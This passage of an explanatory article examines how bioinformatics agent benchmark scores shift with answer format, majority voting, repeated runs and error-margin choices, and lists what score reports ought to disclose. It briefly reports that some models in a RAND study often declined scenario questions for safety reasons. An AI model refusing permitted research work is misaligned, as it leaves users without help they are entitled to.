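On GPQA-Diamond, accuracy fell by more than 20% when the answer options were removed, and the best models scored 60%. The models' ranking also changed, with WizardLM 2 and Llama 4 Scout dropping sharply. On MMLU-Pro, R1-Distill Llama 70B and Gemma-3 27B fell considerably in the ranking, while GPT-4.1 Nano, GPT-4o Mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku were among the models that rose. Several of these changes were statistically significant.

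Chandak and colleagues suggest that the models that rose had been optimised for chat, where users don't supply options, but they didn't test this explanation. The rankings stayed highly stable when they used three different models as graders.

A BixBench agent's position can change only through the grading and mapping, because its answer is fixed. If two agents have the same recovery rate and keep all their accepted answers, forced choice preserves their order. But suppose agent A gets 50% on open answers and has a recovery rate of 0.20, while agent B gets 45% and has a rate of 0.40:

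A: 0.50 + 0.50 × 0.20 = 60%

B: 0.45 + 0.55 × 0.40 = 67%

Agent B overtakes agent A because B's wrong answers are more often close to the correct option. Which agent is better depends on the use. A small numerical error may be harmless in a rough survey of a dataset, but not in a calculation that determines a patient's treatment.

### When other things change with the format

Laurent reports that scores were 26 to 46 points lower on LABBench2 than on LAB-Bench, depending on the model and type of task. LABBench2 replaced multiple-choice questions with open ones, so readers could easily mistake the drop for an effect of removing the answer options.

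But the tasks changed as well. Most of the literature questions are new, and some are reworded versions of old ones. The database questions cover more sources and more obscure records. The original figure questions gave the model the figure as an image, but in the new default version it has to find the right paper first. The cloning tasks now require a complete laboratory protocol instead of an answer about one part of it. Laurent attributes the drop to all these changes together, including the open answers.

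LABBench2 isolates the effect of retrieval by presenting figure and table questions in three versions: with the image, with the whole paper, or with neither. All three require open answers, and performance falls from each version to the next. Measuring the effect of answer options would require a similar test, such as giving the same models the reworded literature questions with and without their old options.

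Confusion about the format persists in later work. *Bioinfoysis Technical Report* describes LABBench2 as 2,457 multiple-choice questions, while Laurent counts 1,912 tasks and stresses that the answers are open-ended.

A report from the policy research organisation RAND, *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (Lee, Worland and colleagues, 2026), comes closer to a controlled comparison. The researchers tested whether seven language models, running as agents with web access, could identify suitable software for biological tasks. One set of questions described the tasks in general terms, and another placed them in specific research scenarios. The researchers asked both sets in multiple-choice and open formats.

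On the general questions, many of the seven models scored at or near 80% in both formats. All seven did worse on the scenario questions. Some often declined to answer these for safety reasons, but models that answered nearly all of them also scored lower. The content of the questions therefore clearly affected scores, while the format had no obvious effect on the general set.

This is consistent with the BixBench results, because answer options add little to an open-answer score that is already near 80%. It is also harder to be nearly right about a program's name than about a percentage. And a model with similar totals in both formats may have answered different questions correctly in each.

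### Voting in forced choice

Majority voting only works if different runs can give the same answer. Suppose five runs on the question about the two bacterial strains give 33%, 36%, 38%, 57% and 58%. As open answers, all five differ, so none wins. If the options are 12%, 35%, 58% and 81%, a mapping model that picks the nearest number turns the five answers into three votes for 35% and two for 58%.

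The reference answer to this question is 35%. A judge model with a 1% tolerance rejects all five open answers, so the runs score 0%. Under forced choice, three of the same five runs are correct, which gives a score of 60%, or 100% if only the majority vote is scored.

If each run has an 80% chance of being right, at least three of five will be right about 94% of the time, so voting raises accuracy. Voting lowers accuracy if the chance is 40%, because at least three will then be right only about 32% of the time.

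Axon's results show both effects. Its 89.2% is 223 correct answers out of 250, from five runs of 50 questions. Mirror Physics reports that the 27 errors were on only ten questions. Axon answered five of those ten incorrectly in at least three runs, including three that it got wrong every time. The correct option had a clear majority on the other 45 questions.

A strict majority rule would therefore give 45 correct answers, or 90.0%, one fewer than the published 92.0% requires. The extra answer could have come from a question where the correct option got two votes and the three wrong votes went to different options, or where a tie was resolved in its favor. The rule for such cases raised the score by two percentage points, which is also the gap between Axon and K-Dense Web.

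After Mirror Physics revised the three questions that Axon always got wrong, Axon answered all three correctly. The company still counted them as errors in its published score. Counting them as correct would have raised the voted score to 98.0%.

A voted score is legitimate if the product also runs five times and votes. A customer who runs Axon once on similar questions should expect accuracy closer to 89.2%.

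### Repeated runs and margins of error

The 550 gradings in bio-xyz's results cover only 50 different questions. Repeating a question shows how consistently the agent answers it, but adds little information about other questions. How much a repeat adds depends on ρ, the correlation between the outcomes of two attempts at the same question. ρ is 0 if the attempts are as independent as attempts at different questions, and 1 if they always have the same outcome.

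For N gradings in total and k attempts per question, the standard error of a score p is

SE = √( p(1 − p) / N × [1 + (k − 1)ρ] )

The 95% margin is about 1.96 times this value. For bio-xyz's open-answer score of 71.3%, N is 550 and k is 11:

| Correlation between attempts | 95% margin |
|---|---|
| 0 | ±3.8 points |
| 0.5 | ±9.3 points |
| 0.67 | ±10.5 points |
| 1 | ±12.5 points |

The first row corresponds to the repository's published interval, and the last row to the extreme case in which repeated attempts at a question always agree. Axon's error counts imply a correlation of roughly two thirds between attempts at the same question, because three questions produced 15 of its 27 errors. If bio-xyz's agent is similar, its margin of error is about ±10 points. Reducing that margin much would require more questions, because even 100 attempts per question would hardly change it.

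These margins treat the 50 questions as a sample of bioinformatics work in general. Repeated runs are more useful to someone interested only in how the agent does on these particular questions. With a correlation of two thirds, the margin for these questions alone would be about ±2 points.

Published error bars often don't make clear which kind of uncertainty they describe. Mirror Physics gives ±1.4 points for Axon's voted score and attributes it to bootstrapping (repeated resampling) across questions. But resampling 50 questions with 46 correct gives a standard error of about 3.8 points, so the ±1.4 probably reflects variation between runs. Navarro and colleagues state that their error bars show variation between runs.

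Publishing only the best run can also raise a score. bio-xyz reports a forced-choice average of 90.0% over 11 runs and a best run of 96.0%. If it had published only the best run, its score would have been 6 percentage points higher with no improvement to its agent.

Small tests have wide margins of error even without repeats. The 95% interval for K-Dense Web's 45 correct answers is about 79% to 96%, so its one-question difference from Axon is no evidence that either agent is better. *CoRefine* calculates that random picks from five options would usually score between 14.6% and 25.4% on the 205 questions.

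### Why the difference between formats is more certain

The gain from forced choice is the difference between two scores, and it can be measured more precisely than either score. Hard questions tend to lower both scores, so a sample with too many of them changes the difference much less than it changes either score.

If forced choice turns b wrong answers into correct ones and c correct answers into wrong ones, out of n questions, then

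difference = (b − c) / n

SE = √( b + c − (b − c)² / n ) / n

For Weidener and colleagues' agent, b is 32, c is 0 and n is 205, so the difference is 15.6 points, with a 95% margin of ±5.0. The individual scores have margins of about ±6.8 points for open answers and ±6.6 for forced choice. Treating the scores as results from two unrelated sets of questions would widen the margin on the difference to ±9.5 points.

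The same holds for bio-xyz's run under the cautious assumption that repeats always agree. If no accepted open answer lost its point, the difference is 18.7 ± 10.8 points, which is still a wide interval but excludes zero.

The 15-point gain from forced choice was estimated precisely, but only for one agent with one judge model, one mapping model and one set of distractors. The gain may not be the same in other setups.

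The same comparison works for two agents if their makers publish results for every question. Only questions that one agent got right and the other got wrong help separate them. K-Dense Web and Axon both missed bix-16-q1 and bix-61-q5, for instance, so those two questions don't help.

### What a report has to state

Reporting results in several formats need not cost much. Chandak and colleagues found that collecting and grading open answers from 17 models usually cost no more than running the multiple-choice version. The extra cost is even smaller for BixBench, because the agent does the analysis only once and each further format needs just a short reply from another model.

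For a BixBench score to be comparable with others, its report should state:

- **The questions.** This includes the version, the number of questions, and any changes to the wording or reference answers.
- **The agent.** Besides the underlying model, the report should cover tools, web access, time limits and any instructions written after studying the benchmark. Mirror Physics points to MatBench Discovery, a materials science benchmark whose leaderboard separates entrants that follow a strict protocol from those that don't.
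- **The grading of open answers.** Readers need the grader for each question, the tolerance for numbers, and the judge model's name and prompt.
- **The mapping to options.** The report should name the mapping model and give its prompt, the options and the exact inputs, including whether it reads the notebook. It should also state whether the model can choose a refusal option or "no match".
- **The runs.** A score may be a single run, an average, a vote or the best of several attempts. A voted score needs its tie-breaking rule and the average score without voting. Edison Scientific's leaderboard for BixBench3 also lists each model's average cost and output length, which would help readers judge whether extra runs are worthwhile.
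- **The margin of error.** The report should specify whether it covers variation between runs, between questions or both.
- **The competitors' scores.** Each copied score needs its source, date and format, and scores from different formats belong in separate charts.
- **The individual results.** A file with every open answer, verdict and chosen option lets others recalculate the score in another format.
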